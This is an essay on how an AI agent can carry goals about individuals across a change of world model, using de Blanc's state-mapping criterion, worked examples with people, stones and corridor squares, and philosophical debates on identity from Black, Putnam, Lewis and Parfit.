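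All three tasks can therefore be done with predicates if they involve only people the old model lists and facts it can express. Predicates can fall short when the new model adds something, such as a virus. The old model has no predicate "Ann carries the virus" to pull back. As long as Ann has no symptoms, φ may map the states where she is infected and healthy to the same old state, and the agent then gives both the same score. To start tracking her infection, the agent must know which parts of the new model are Ann. If the new model includes a third person in the building, the agent can't use φ to count her either, because no old state mentions her. Discoveries like these are a common reason to adopt a new model, so the case for carrying over only truths is weakest when an agent has the most to learn.

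### When a state map comes from matching objects

Some state maps do contain an object correspondence. Suppose that an old state is a list of properties (t₁, …, tₙ), one entry for each old object, and that a new state is a similar list for the new objects. The map φ comes from an object correspondence if each old object k has its own set of new objects, Cₖ, such that

φ(s) = (φ₁(s restricted to C₁), …, φₙ(s restricted to Cₙ)),

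and no new object belongs to two of these sets. In words, each old object's properties depend only on the properties of the new objects assigned to it. Some new objects may be left over. For a probabilistic φ, a natural version is that φ(t | s) is a product of separate probabilities, one for each old object.

This is essentially Beckers and Halpern's condition for a constructive abstraction. Their map goes from a detailed model to a coarser one, as φ does when the new model is the more detailed. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) describes the same arrangement as clusters of low-level variables, each aligned with one high-level variable, plus a set of forgotten variables. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) calls it a "disjoint variable alignment".

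If the new objects can take any combination of values and φ is deterministic, the condition is easy to test. Each old object gets a list of the new objects that can change its properties by changing alone, and the condition holds if no two lists overlap. For example, a new model might replace Ann and Bea each with a heart and a brain, and φ might map each woman to "safe" if both her organs are working. Ann's list contains her heart and brain, and Bea's contains hers, so the map meets the condition. In the two-bit example, Ann's list is {u} and Bea's is {u, v}, so the map does not.

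Without the ban on overlaps, every φ would pass, because the agent could assign all the new objects to every old one. But the ban also excludes some sensible maps. Beckers and Halpern describe a falling body by its velocity, height and mass, and map these to kinetic and potential energy. Both energies depend on the mass, so their lists overlap. These are quantities, not individuals, but two neighbouring houses that share a wall would break the condition in the same way.

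An agent might try to avoid matching objects by requiring only that the map between states respect interventions. Beckers and Halpern conjectured that a map that does this fully, which they call a strong abstraction, must be constructive under a few minor technical conditions. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) gives examples of strong abstractions that are not constructive, but whether these refute the conjecture depends on those conditions. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) also gives a map that isn't constructive for any choice of clusters.

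### Searching only among such maps

The agent could restrict De Blanc's search to maps that meet the condition. It would assign new objects to old ones, choose a small table φₖ for each old object, and then minimise the same total divergence as before.

This makes the map far smaller. For the models with thirty yes-or-no facts, an unrestricted φ has more than a billion billion entries. If each old fact depends on a single new one, φ needs only thirty tables with two free numbers each, or sixty numbers in total. But the agent still has to choose which new fact each old fact depends on, and there are about 2.7 × 10³² ways to pair thirty facts one to one. It also has to compute the divergence over a billion states for each candidate, unless the models' dynamics can be broken up too.

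The restriction can also exclude the best map. In the two-bit example, Ann's exact translation requires u and Bea's requires both u and v. A restricted φ can therefore carry over either woman exactly but not both. If it assigns u to Ann and v to Bea, its best translation for Bea is a fifty-fifty guess in every state. The sensor part of the total that compares A₁ with A₀φ is then 4 bits, one for each new state, and no other assignment lowers it. An agent whose goal is to protect Bea would value every new state at 0.5 and have no reason to rescue her, even though it could have used the unrestricted φ to determine exactly when she was in danger.

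Running both searches and comparing them would probably be better. If the unrestricted map scores close to zero and the best restricted map scores much worse, the agent can go on using the old truths but shouldn't assume it has found the people. The comparison needs some tolerance. According to *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019), high-level models in science are generally only approximate abstractions, and a strict test would reject even the proton as a match for the atom's centre of mass.

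Someone or something must also first divide the new model into objects, since de Blanc's matrices don't supply a division. Trying every division is impractical. By Garrabrant's count, a set of 8 states has 1,681 factorizations and a set of 16 has about 182 billion. Image models that learn to sort a scene into objects are usually given part of the answer in advance. *Sensitivity of Slot-Based Object-Centric Models to their Number of Slots* (2023) explains that engineers typically fix the number of slots, one for each expected object, before training. The paper describes two common failures, splitting single objects and merging separate ones, and raises the question of whether a tree should be one object or many branches and leaves.

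Under strong assumptions, however, a learner can recover the division from the data. In *Provably Learning Object-Centric Representations*, Brady, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) assume that each pixel depends on at most one object, and that the pixels of one object can't be separated into independent groups. They prove that if a model reconstructs the images perfectly and its own slots never share a pixel, it must put each true object in its own slot. Their theorem is about smooth functions and doesn't cover bits, but the same idea would favour Bea. If we treat the two sensor readings as pixels, each depends on one object in the old division, but in the new one the second reading depends on both u and v. Real images violate the first assumption whenever one person's shadow falls on another. The theorem also recovers the slots only up to reordering, so it can guarantee that Ann and Bea have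 separate slots, but not which slot is Ann's.

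## What happens when two individuals look the same to the model?

Suppose the agent has divided its new model into objects, with one object for Ann and another for Bea. If the two objects follow the same rules and affect the sensors in the same way, de Blanc's score can't determine which of them is Ann. A better search wouldn't help, because the right map and the wrong map have the same score.

### Two stones in two boxes

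A left box and a right box each hold one stone. The stones are a and b in the old model, and c and d in the new one. The old model has two states, "a left" and "b left", with the other stone on the right. The new model's states are likewise "c left" and "d left". The agent can leave the stones where they are ("stay") or exchange them ("swap"). Its sensor detects only that there is a stone in each box, so it always gives the same reading. Both models have the same matrices.

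```
Stay     Swap     Sensor
1 0      0 1      1 1
0 1      1 0
```

Two maps pair the states one to one. One treats c as a, so it sends "c left" to "a left". The other treats d as a, so it sends "c left" to "b left". Each scores zero, the best possible score, with its inverse as the back map. For example, if the agent starts from "c left" and uses the map that treats d as a, the old state is "b left". A swap in the old model gives "a left", which the back map turns into "d left", as the new model predicts. But for the same state of the new model, a is in the left box under one map and not under the other.

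The agent has no evidence for either answer. A φ that represents this uncertainty by sending each new state to each old state with probability one half scores 8 bits. There are two actions, each with two columns to compare in two directions, and each of the eight comparisons loses one bit. No choice of back map lowers the total. Even a φ that gives one answer 90% probability, with a deterministic back map, scores 1.2 bits. The criterion therefore penalises maps that represent the agent's uncertainty. De Blanc's hill-climbing would most likely end at one of the exact maps, and the random starting values would determine which.

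Two of de Blanc's requirements also conflict in this example. He wants φ to depend only on the structure of the models and to be an isomorphism whenever the models are isomorphic. Exchanging the labels "c" and "d" doesn't change the new model's structure, so a rule that uses only structure must return the same φ after the exchange. The same holds for "a" and "b". The only φ that stays the same under both exchanges is the even spread, which isn't an isomorphism.

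### Why the score can't break the tie

The problem affects any model with a symmetry, a rearrangement of its states that leaves its dynamics and observations unchanged. A permutation matrix σ, which has a single 1 in each row and column, represents the rearrangement. It is a symmetry of the new model if σT₁(x)σ⁻¹ = T₁(x) for every action x, and A₁σ = A₁. In the stones example, σ exchanges "c left" and "d left".

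We now replace φ with φσ, which rearranges the new states before translating them, and φ⁻¹ with σ⁻¹φ⁻¹. The four parts of the score change as follows.

- The new model's transitions: the detour φ⁻¹T₀(x)φ becomes σ⁻¹[φ⁻¹T₀(x)φ]σ. Since T₁(x) = σ⁻¹T₁(x)σ, both sides of the comparison have had their rows and columns reordered in the same way, and the summed divergence is the same.
- The old model's transitions: the detour becomes φσT₁(x)σ⁻¹φ⁻¹, which equals φT₁(x)φ⁻¹.
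- The new model's readings: A₀φ becomes A₀φσ. Since A₁ = A₁σ, both sides have had their columns reordered in the same way, which again leaves the sum unchanged.
- The old model's readings: A₁φ⁻¹ becomes A₁σ⁻¹φ⁻¹, which equals A₁φ⁻¹.

So φ and φσ have the same score, whether or not φ is a good map. A symmetry τ of the old model also leaves the score unchanged if the agent replaces φ with τφ and φ⁻¹ with φ⁻¹τ⁻¹. The algebra is the same, with the two models' roles exchanged. No published paper seems to state this result for de Blanc's score, though these few lines are enough to check it.

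The number of tied maps grows quickly. If both models contain ten interchangeable stones, there are 3,628,800 ways to pair them, all with the same score.

Two objects can be look-alikes in this sense even if their situations differ. The stones c and d are never in the same box, and the agent can follow either one through any number of swaps, but it can't connect the stone it is following to the old name "a".

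### Keeping both maps

The agent could keep both exact maps and give each a probability of one half. For any single state, this gives the same answer as the evenly spread φ, which puts a in the left box with probability one half. But the two approaches differ over time. Under either exact map, a is in the same box before and after "stay", so an agent that keeps both maps is certain that a hasn't moved. An agent with the evenly spread φ translates each moment separately. It finds a equally likely to be in either box both before and after, so it gives only a one-half chance that a hasn't moved, even though nobody touched the stone.

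Keeping both maps also helps if the agent later finds out which stone is a. It can then discard the wrong map, which corrects its translation of every other state at the same time.

This would be a change to de Blanc's method, which returns a single φ. He separates uncertainty about which model is correct from uncertainty about which state the world is in, and suggests it might be better to drop the distinction. He doesn't discuss uncertainty about which map is correct, which the agent would still have here even if it knew both the right model and the exact state.

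### A sensor that reads an engraving

Suppose each stone has an engraving, and a second sensor reads the one in the left box with 90% accuracy. Both models include this sensor, and c is in fact a. The exchange of c and d is then no longer a symmetry, because it changes the predicted readings. The right map still scores zero. The wrong map predicts each reading with probability 0.1 where the true figure is 0.9, and the other way round, so each column costs

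0.9 · log₂(0.9/0.1) + 0.1 · log₂(0.1/0.9) ≈ 2.54 bits.

There are four such columns, two in each direction, for a total of about 10.1 bits. (The formula printed in de Blanc's paper would miss this. Its sensor terms happen to have matching dimensions here, and they give the wrong map a score of zero.)

With an accuracy of 51%, the wrong map's penalty is only about 0.005 bits. The criterion still picks the right map, but a small modelling error could reverse the choice. Suppose the builders of the old model estimated the sensor's accuracy from 2,500 trials with the stones in known positions. The standard error would be one percentage point, so the estimate would fall below 50% about one time in six. If the estimate were 49% and the new model had the correct 51%, the wrong map would fit perfectly and the right one would have a penalty of 0.005 bits. The agent would choose the wrong map, and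 its output would not show how close the decision was.

An agent that keeps both maps could use the scores to set their odds, for example by halving a map's weight for every bit in its score. With the 90% sensor, it would favour the right map by about 1,100 to 1. With the 51% sensor, it would give the right map a probability of only 50.1%, which seems fair for such weak evidence. This weighting is only a rule of thumb, because De Blanc's score counts every state once and isn't a probability.

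### Merging the states instead

Exact bisimulation avoids an arbitrary choice by giving up the distinction. With only the original sensor, "c left" and "d left" give the same reading, and every action from either state leads to a state that also gives that reading. The largest bisimulation therefore puts them in one group, along with both old states. If the agent merges each group into a single state, its model has one state, "a stone in each box", and neither action changes it. The question "is a in the left box?" has no answer in this model, because the merged state covers one case where a is on the left and one where it is on the right.

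The same thing happens with every symmetry σ, because the states s and σs give the same readings and their successors match in the same way, which makes s and σs bisimilar. Exact bisimulation therefore loses the distinction between individuals wherever a symmetry leaves de Blanc's score tied.

With the engraving sensor, exact bisimulation has the opposite weakness. Readings of 51% and 49% are different, so it distinguishes the two states and matches each old state to the correct new one. But if the sensor's accuracy is 51% in the old model and 50.5% in the new one, no old state gives exactly the same readings as any new state, so the bisimulation relates none of them. De Blanc's score would still select the right map despite that small difference.

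### Goals that survive the tie

None of this matters to an agent that only wants a stone in each box. The table gives the probability of three statements when the new model is in the state "c left" and the agent has only the original sensor.

| Method | a is in the left box | a is in the same box after "stay" | Each box holds a stone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map that treats c as a | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Map that treats d as a | 0 | 1 | 1 |
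| Even spread | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both exact maps, half each | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Merged state | Undefined | Undefined | 1 |

The result in the last column holds generally. Suppose φ is an isomorphism and σ exchanges look-alikes in the new model. Then φσ = πφ, where π = φσφ⁻¹ is the matching exchange in the old model. The tied maps therefore differ only by a permutation of the old individuals. If the goal doesn't depend on which individual is which, the agent can use any of these maps or average over them. It can also safely merge s with σs, since the goal gives both the same value.

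This has two limits. If φ is only approximate, a tied map may not be a reshuffling of the old individuals. For example, if the old model has two people and the new one has three look-alikes, two tied maps could leave out different people and disagree about how many are safe. Bisimulation can also merge states that differ in more than who is who. No sensor detects the coin under the table, so bisimulation would merge heads and tails and erase a goal about the coin, even though that goal doesn't depend on anyone's identity.

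### Black's two spheres

Philosophers have long argued over whether two different things could be exactly alike. According to the principle of the identity of indiscernibles, which philosophers associate with Leibniz, if x and y have all their properties in common, they are the same thing. According to the notes *Identity of Indiscernibles*, it is hard to word the principle so that it is neither obviously false nor trivially true. For example, it becomes trivial if "being identical with a" counts as a property, since only a can have that property.

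*The Identity of Indiscernibles* (Black, 1952) is a dialogue between A and B that attacks the principle that things with all the same properties are identical. B describes a universe that contains only two spheres of pure iron, each a mile in diameter, with the same temperature and colour. Whatever is true of one is true of the other, including its distance from a sphere like itself. When A asks him to call one of them "a", B asks which one, and says A is "just pretending to use a name." An observer could enter, see one sphere on the left and name it, but that would be a different universe with a third thing in it.

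A replies that it is meaningless to say there are two spheres if nobody could ever tell them apart. B disagrees, because evidence can show that there are two things without showing which is which. Two magnetic poles very close together, for example, produce a characteristic field even if nobody can examine them separately.

The agent is better placed to name its stones than anyone is to name Black's spheres, because it is an observer with a left and a right. It can pick out "the stone now in the left box" and follow it. But B's point about counting still applies. The agent's models and sensor establish that there are two stones, but this doesn't help it decide which is a. Black's example leaves open whether there is any fact about which sphere is which. There is such a fact about the stones, since the old name "a" belongs to one of them, but the new model doesn't record it.

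Black's conclusion remains controversial. *Back to Black* (Calosi and Varzi 2014) continues his dialogue with a popular reply, that his universe contains a single sphere located in two places at once. The character B objects that A can't distinguish this from a universe with one sphere in one place, so the reply just denies that there can be two indiscernible things. The symmetry proof doesn't depend on who is right, because the maps would tie even if the two stones differed in many ways, as long as the models left those differences out.

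### Names that could refer to anything

Quine and Putnam argued that reference is uncertain even when no two things look the same. In Quine's version, each word for a physical thing refers to that thing's "cosmic complement", the whole universe except that thing. "Ann" then refers to everything but Ann, and "is safe" is true of the complements of safe things. Every sentence keeps its truth value, so knowing which sentences are true can't show that "Ann" refers to Ann.

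In the appendix to *Reason, Truth and History*, Putnam (1981) presents a theorem about any interpretation of a language in which at least one predicate is true of some things and not others in some possible world. He claims that a second, different interpretation makes the same sentences true in every possible world. His proof shuffles the individuals in each world and reinterprets the predicates to match.

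This is easy to do with the stones. Suppose "a" refers to c. Now let "a" refer to d instead, and let "in the left box" mean in the right box. The sentence "a is in the left box" is then true exactly when d is in the right box, which is exactly when c is in the left box. Both parts of the sentence have changed meaning, but it has the same truth value as before in every state.

Since φ carries over only the truth of whole statements, it doesn't distinguish these two interpretations, but the agent acts the same under both. The tie between look-alikes is worse for the agent because the tied maps give some statements different truth values. In the state "c left", one map makes "a is in the left box" true and the other makes it false.

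De Blanc's fixed sensors and motors limit this kind of reinterpretation. If the word "left" has to agree with what the left-hand sensor detects, nobody can reinterpret it to mean "right". The philosopher Jody Azzouni points out that Putnam always begins with two sorts of constraint on reference, "operational" constraints and theoretical ones, which are usually a set of sentences that must stay true. Theoretical constraints alone can do little to fix what words refer to. Sensor readings seem to be the agent's nearest equivalent of operational constraints, and they help only if they differ between the two individuals.

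Putnam's theorem also fails in some finite cases, which matters because de Blanc's models are finite. Barr (1997), in *Note on a Theorem of Putnam's*, reports a counterexample from Ed Keenan, the relation "is the same thing as" on a set of two things. Barr shows that the theorem holds for infinite sets, but that on a finite set, sentences can determine any relation that stays the same under every shuffle of the individuals. "Is the same stone as" and "is a different stone from" are such relations. "Is a" is not, because a shuffle can make it true of b. So even in a finite model, where Putnam's argument is weakest, sentences alone can't determine which stone is a. The same distinction applies to goals, which are safe if they don't depend on which individual is which.

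According to PhilPapers' *The Model Theoretic Argument*, Putnam meant the result to discredit metaphysical realism, roughly the view that the world is as it is independently of how anyone describes it. He didn't conclude that words could refer to anything. An engineer can ignore the dispute over realism but still has to give the agent something besides true sentences to connect the name "Ann" to Ann.

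### Real people aren't identical stones

Two people whom both models describe in detail probably won't look the same to either model, because people differ in so many ways. Ann and Bea have different faces, voices, fingerprints and habits, and an ordinary camera tells two faces apart better than the 90% sensor tells the engravings apart. It doesn't take many differences to single someone out. If a record contains thirty independent yes-or-no facts, each equally likely to be true or false, the chance that anyone else in a city of a million people matches it is about one in a thousand. Real facts about people are correlated, so an agent would need more of them, but it could easily have more.

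But detail alone doesn't remove a symmetry. Black's character B extends his example to a universe where everything has an exact double on the opposite side of a central point, including Napoleon and the Battle of Waterloo. Each Napoleon is as complicated as the real one, yet the two are indistinguishable. This is far-fetched for people, but it could be ordinary for software. If someone copies a program that has a mind onto a second server, the two copies start out with identical code and memory.

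The copies soon have different conversations and acquire different memories, but this may not solve the problem. Both still run the same code, so if the model treats the servers alike, exchanging everything about the two copies gives another state that the model allows, with the same behaviour and readings. The exchange is still a symmetry of the model, even though the copies are no longer alike. De Blanc's score therefore can't determine which copy is copy 1, which matters if the old goal is to keep copy 1 running but not if it is to keep at least one copy running.

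The same can happen with people, depending on how a model stores their differences. If the old model treats Ann's face as a permanent feature of the entry "Ann", the camera readings it predicts depend on where that entry is. Exchanging Ann and Bea then changes the predicted readings, so the two are not interchangeable. But if a face is a changeable property, like a place or a state of health, and every entry follows the same laws, then exchanging the two entries, faces included, is a symmetry however different the women look. The agent can still carry over the goal "protect the person with this face", since that description moves with the face, but it would then protect a stranger who had surgery to look like Ann.

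A symmetry in either the old model or the new one is enough for a tie. Suppose an agent adopts a new model that records everyone's DNA, but its old model lists only each person's place and health, with the same rules for all. Swapping Ann and Bea throughout is then a symmetry of the old model, and the extra detail in the new one doesn't break the tie. The invented agent that had to protect Ann and Bea had an old model like this.

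A sparse record causes a milder version of the same problem. If the old model has only ten of those yes-or-no facts about Ann, about 977 other people in the city match her description. Even if the new model has thousands of facts about each of them, the agent still can't tell which one the record was about. To narrow them down, the agent needs information that de Blanc's score leaves out, such as a name Ann answers to or a memory of where she was when the model changed.

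## What happens when the new model splits, merges or drops an individual?

With two interchangeable stones, the agent has as many candidates as names. But a new model can contain two things where the old one had one, one thing where it had two, or nothing at all. De Blanc's maps are meant to give an answer in each case, usually a fraction, while a list of names would have to treat each case differently. Apart from de Blanc's corridor, the worked examples below are new, and nobody else has checked the arithmetic.

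### One old square, two new ones

In the corridor that grows from four squares to five, each state is the agent standing on a particular square. The map between states is therefore also a map between squares, and each square can be treated as an individual. In de Blanc's own version, the agent can see both ends of the corridor, and his best map blends the middle squares. His φ⁻¹ spreads each old square over the new ones as follows (some rows sum to slightly less than 1 because of rounding).

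| Old square | New 1 | New 2 | New 3 | New 4 | New 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.014 | 0.715 | 0.270 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0 | 0.283 | 0.715 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the other direction, φ sends new square 3 to old square 2 with probability 0.503 and to old square 3 with probability 0.496. It sends each of the remaining new squares to a single old one.

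Suppose the old goal was to stand on square 2, because a painting hangs there. Pulling this goal back through φ gives the five new squares values of 0, 1, 0.503, 0 and 0, so the agent walks to new square 2, which seems sensible. A list of names requires a further choice. It could link "square 2" to new square 2 alone and ignore the overlap with new square 3, or link it to both. Linking it to both requires a rule for turning facts about the parts into facts about the whole, and no single rule works for every statement. If someone has mopped new square 2 but not new square 3, square 2 is presumably not clean, since a place is clean only if all of it is. But if someone is standing on new square 3, square 2 is arguably occupied, because one occupied part is enough.

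### What a round trip loses

De Blanc notes that translating from one model to the other and back nearly recovers the starting point, because both products, φφ⁻¹ and φ⁻¹φ, are close to an identity matrix. The end squares return to themselves with probability 1, but the middle square of the five does so with probability only 0.276. It is more likely to come back as either neighbour, with probability 0.360 for the left and 0.355 for the right. If each square stood for a person, the third person would usually come back as someone else.

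The old squares do better, and an inner one returns to itself with probability of about 0.85. (One printed entry is wrong. It gives old square 3 a probability of 0.137 of coming back as old square 1, but multiplying the paper's own matrices gives about 0.001, and the printed column adds up to 1.136.)

These losses compound. After two round trips, an inner old square comes back as itself with probability of about 0.74. After ten, old square 2 comes back as itself with probability 0.47, as old square 3 with probability 0.43, and as the left end of the corridor with probability 0.09. The 0.09 is an artifact of the hill-climbing search, which left a 1.4% chance of old square 2 becoming new square 1. Moving this chance to new square 2 would lower the total divergence. Without leftover chances like this one, the probabilities for old square 2 would approach an even split between the two inner squares.

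A real agent may well go through a long series of models, though it is unlikely to switch back and forth between two. If each of a hundred changes preserves a name's referent with probability 0.99, and mistakes never cancel out, the chance that the name still has its original referent at the end is about 37%. The agent could avoid this buildup of errors by keeping its first model and mapping each later one directly to it. But neighbouring models are usually much easier to match than the first and the hundredth.

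### Two names for one woman

Suppose the agent discovers that Ann and Bea are one woman with two names. The natural φ sends states where she is safe to "both safe" and states where she is in danger to "neither safe". The goals "protect Ann" and "protect both" then work as they should. But an agent that counts safe people would count her twice, so it would rescue her over Carl if it could save only one of them. Mix-ups between individuals don't affect this goal, but a merger distorts it. A list of names handles the merger better, because both names can point to the same woman and the agent can count people instead of names.

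De Blanc's criterion would also reject the natural φ. Suppose one available action is to wait, which changes nothing in either model. In the old model, "only Ann safe" then leads to "only Ann safe" with certainty. The detour through the new model gives that state zero probability, because the natural φ never returns it, so the total divergence is infinite. In general, φ must be able to return every state that is reachable in the old model. If the sensors show each woman's condition exactly, the new model gives the reading "Ann safe, Bea in danger" zero probability. Every possible pair of maps then has infinite divergence, so the search cannot choose between them.

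A programmer could fix this by adding a small chance of error to every prediction. The size of that chance would determine how readily the agent gives up an old possibility, and the method includes no rule for setting it.

### Nobody there

A new model may also drop a distinction that the old one made. Suppose it collapses the two stones into one state, "a stone in each box", while the old model still has "a left" and "b left". φ now has to spread that single state over the two old ones, with probability q for "a left". Each of the two actions, "stay" and "swap", contributes −log₂ q − log₂(1 − q), so the total is

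−2 log₂ q − 2 log₂(1 − q).

This has a minimum of 4 bits at q = 1/2, so the agent assigns "a is in the left box" a value of 1/2. When the new model kept two states, the same criterion penalised the even spread and led to one of two arbitrary answers. The criterion gives the cautious answer only if the new model can't express the difference.

An individual can also disappear. Suppose a household robot's old model includes a spirit that is either content or angry. Making an offering leaves it content, and waiting changes nothing. The new model has no spirit and, for simplicity, only one state. A list of names could leave the spirit's entry blank, but the probabilities in each column of φ must add up to 1, so φ can't show that the spirit is absent. If q is the probability that the spirit is content, waiting contributes −log₂ q − log₂(1 − q) and the offering contributes −2 log₂ q. The total is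 smallest at q = 3/4. If the old model had a second kind of offering with the same effect, the total would be smallest at q = 5/6.

So the robot concludes that a spirit it no longer believes in is probably content, and its confidence depends on how many kinds of offering the old model included. This does little harm, because every action now has the same value with respect to the spirit, so the old goal no longer affects the robot's choices. But the same would happen to Ann if the new model merely left her out, because φ doesn't let the agent distinguish a person who never existed from one the new model omits.

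### Three readings of a fraction

Suppose Ann's entry in the old model matches two people in the new one, P and Q, with a weight of 0.5 each. The weights could mean that one of them is Ann and the agent doesn't know which. They could mean that P and Q are each Ann to some degree. Or they could mean that P and Q together make up what the old model represented as Ann, and each accounts for half of her.

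| Reading | Could a test settle who Ann is? | Must the figures for P and Q add up to 1? |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Yes | Yes, if exactly one of them is Ann |
| Partial sameness | No | No |
| Shared credit | No | Yes |

The choice of reading affects what the agent should do. Suppose it can save only one of the two, and an easy test would reveal which of them is Ann, if either is. On the ignorance reading, the test raises the expected value of a rescue from 0.5 to 1, so the agent should run it. On the other two readings, there is nothing for the test to find.

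De Blanc calls the output of φ a probability distribution, which suggests ignorance, but no inspection of the corridor could reveal which old square the middle one "really" is. The 0.503 comes from a compromise between prediction errors, and the 3/4 for the spirit comes from counting actions. Partial sameness fits the corridor better, but the columns still have to add up to 1, so φ⁻¹ couldn't give P and Q 0.9 each even if both resembled Ann almost perfectly. An agent with only the matrices can't determine which reading is right, and the stones show why it needs to know. If the new model keeps the stones distinct, the correct 0.5 reflects ignorance about a real fact, whereas if it merges them, the same 0.5 reflects only that the model no longer represents that fact.

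### Counterparts

In *Counterpart Theory and Quantified Modal Logic* (1968), the philosopher David Lewis proposed a relation that allows for all these cases, though he was writing about possible worlds rather than world models. According to Lewis, you exist only in the actual world, but other worlds contain counterparts of you, which resemble you closely in important respects and more closely than anything else there does. He postulates that nothing is in two worlds and that, within a single world, nothing is a counterpart of anything but itself.

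He then lists the postulates he chose not to add, so the counterpart relation can split individuals, merge them or leave them unmatched. If a world contains twins who resemble you equally, and far more than anyone else there does, both are your counterparts. Conversely, you can be the counterpart of both twins. You may have no counterpart in a world where nothing is much like you, and something in another world, such as Batman, may not be the counterpart of anything actual.

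The counterpart relation also need not be symmetric or transitive. Lewis imagines someone in another world who is a blend of you and your brother, but closer to your brother. The blend is your counterpart because nobody else in that world is as much like you, but the blend's counterpart in our world is your brother. Mapping you to that world and back can therefore end at your brother, just as the middle square of the corridor can come back as its neighbour. Lewis doesn't have to call your brother your counterpart, because a counterpart of a counterpart need not be a counterpart. De Blanc's maps are matrices, and an agent that chains them by multiplication gives your brother some probability. That is a reason to compare the first and last models directly.

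Ramachandran (2020), in *Chisholm's Modal Paradox(es) and Counterpart Theory*, addresses an older puzzle about such chains, in which a series of small possible changes seems to add up to an impossible one. He argues that a satisfactory solution needs counterparts. He rejects as inadequate a rival strategy that keeps identity but denies that whatever is possibly possible is possible.

Lewis gives no numerical measure of similarity, though. He admits that counterparts raise the same problem as any judgment of similarity, since someone has to decide how much each respect of similarity matters. De Blanc's criterion gives a definite answer, but only by ignoring every similarity except behaviour. Resemblance isn't enough for the agent anyway, since a woman who merely fits the old description may be Ann's best counterpart and still be the wrong person.

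An agent could apply Lewis's rules for whole statements to a list of names. In his translation, something is necessarily true of you if it is true of every counterpart in every world, and possibly true if it is true of at least one. The agent might count Ann as safe if every new match for her is safe, or if at least one is. Under the first rule, a claim about every counterpart is trivially true if there are none. Lewis acknowledges that his translation therefore makes "everything actual necessarily exists" true even if something has no counterpart in some world. Similarly, an agent that had to keep every match for Ann safe would meet that requirement without doing anything once its new model dropped her.

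### When a person divides

In the examples so far, only the description changes. Philosophers have also asked what to think if a person really divided. Derek Parfit's article *Personal Identity* discusses a case from David Wiggins in which surgeons divide someone's brain and put each half in a new body. Both resulting people have the original person's character and apparent memories. The original person either doesn't survive, survives as one of them, or survives as both.

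Each answer has a difficulty. He could survive if only one half of his brain were successfully transplanted, so it would be odd if the success of the other half's transplant counted as his death. Nothing favours one of the two resulting people over the other. And if they are two people, they can't both be identical to him. Parfit (1993) restates the main step in *The Indeterminacy of Identity*. If surgeons transplanted one half and destroyed the other, the resulting person would be him. After division, his relation to each of the two people is intrinsically the same as his relation to that single survivor, but it can't be identity because it branches. Parfit concludes that what matters in survival isn't identity but the R-relation, psychological continuity and connectedness, which can hold between one person and two others. According to the lecture notes *What Matters in Survival*, Parfit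 also thought there was no further fact about which description is true, though "neither is me" may be the best one.

If he is right, an agent that protects Ann could go on valuing whatever bears this relation to her, even when "which one is Ann?" has no single answer. A back map that sends her to two people would not be a failure. Parfit also divides the relation into connectedness and continuity, a distinction that resembles the one between mapping directly and mapping in steps. Connectedness consists of direct links, such as a memory of a particular experience, and it weakens over a lifetime. Continuity requires only an overlapping chain of sufficiently strong links. After a hundred small revisions, an agent's name for Ann might have continuity with almost no connectedness. Parfit's *Personal identity* (1971) held that identity is all-or-nothing only in its logic and is by nature a matter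 of degree, which is close to the partial sameness reading.

Lewis agreed about the R-relation but wanted to keep the common-sense view that identity is what matters. Lecture notes with the same title as his 1976 paper, *Survival and Identity*, set out his reply. A person is a whole made of brief stages, and two stages are I-related if they belong to the same person. Because two people can share stages, the I-relation can branch even though identity can't. Lewis therefore described division as involving two people, C₁ and C₂, who existed all along and shared every stage before the operation. Anyone counting people before the operation could still count one, by treating people who share their present stage as the same for the time being.

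Parfit objected in *Lewis, Perry, and What Matters*: "But isn't this the wrong person?" C₁'s present stage has the R-relation to C₂'s later life, so C₁ supposedly has what matters in his survival, yet that later life belongs to C₂. The two relations coincide between stages but differ when the question is whether C₁ himself survives. Parfit also found it strange to count two people before the operation, because the person there is just like any other single person and counts as two only because of what will happen later.

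Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Survival and Identity"*, replied that C₁ can't have a wish for his own survival alone. The shared stage thinks for both C₁ and C₂, so any wish it has belongs to both. That wish has to be plural, either the weak "let at least one of us survive" or the strong "let all of us survive". If C₁ dies soon after the operation and C₂ lives on, only the weak wish comes true. Lewis thought the weak wish was the relevant one, because C₂ clearly has what matters, and C₁ shared whatever wish C₂ had. This preserves the agreement between the two views only by changing the common-sense wish, which was for "me". He accepted that a singular "me" in the shared thought has no proper referent if it is meant to pick out a person.

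*Fission, sameness, and survival* criticizes Parfit's view, arguing that by his own definitions the R-relation also holds across the branches, so each of the two people would survive as the other. Parfit admitted that it is hard to see how ceasing to exist could be as good as surviving.

Lewis's account is awkward for a person who divides, but it is exactly right for some changes of model. If the agent learns that "Ann" was always a pair of twins who took turns at one job, then its old model represented two people as one. Its instruction to protect Ann now has the ambiguity that Lewis describes. An agent with the weak goal would stop once one twin was safe, while one with the strong goal would go back for the other. Averaging the twins' safety gives 0.5 if only one is safe, which matches neither goal.

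### Particles without an alibi

In de Blanc's opening example an agent moves from classical to quantum physics, and on one view the new theory removes individuality altogether. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Identity and Individuality in Quantum Theory* (2000) explains the argument with two particles of the same kind and two boxes. Classical physics allows four equally likely arrangements: both particles on the left, both on the right, and two with one in each box. The chance of finding one in each is therefore 1/2. Quantum theory doesn't count swapping the particles as a new arrangement. Bosons have three arrangements, so the chance is 1/3 if these are equally likely. Fermions, such as electrons, have only one, with a particle in each box. The physicist Hermann Weyl compared two such particles to identical twins, neither of whom could always say which twin he was.

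Many of the founders of quantum mechanics inferred that particles are not individuals. Some logicians have since developed quasi-set theory, in which a collection can have a number of members but no order, so one can count the electrons but not list them as first, second and third. As *A Realist Approach to Quantum Individuality* (2025) explains, quasi-set theory breaks the classical rule that indistinguishable things are identical.

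This conclusion doesn't follow from the counting alone, because the particles may be individuals that can only enter certain joint states, which would explain the missing arrangements just as well. Some philosophers argue that relations make them individuals. For example, two electrons can have opposite spins even if no property belongs to one and not the other. Critics reply that such a relation presupposes two things, so it can't explain why there are two. In David Bohm's version of quantum mechanics, each particle has its own path, which restores individuality, but some properties that seemed to be the particle's own may then belong partly to the wave that guides it.

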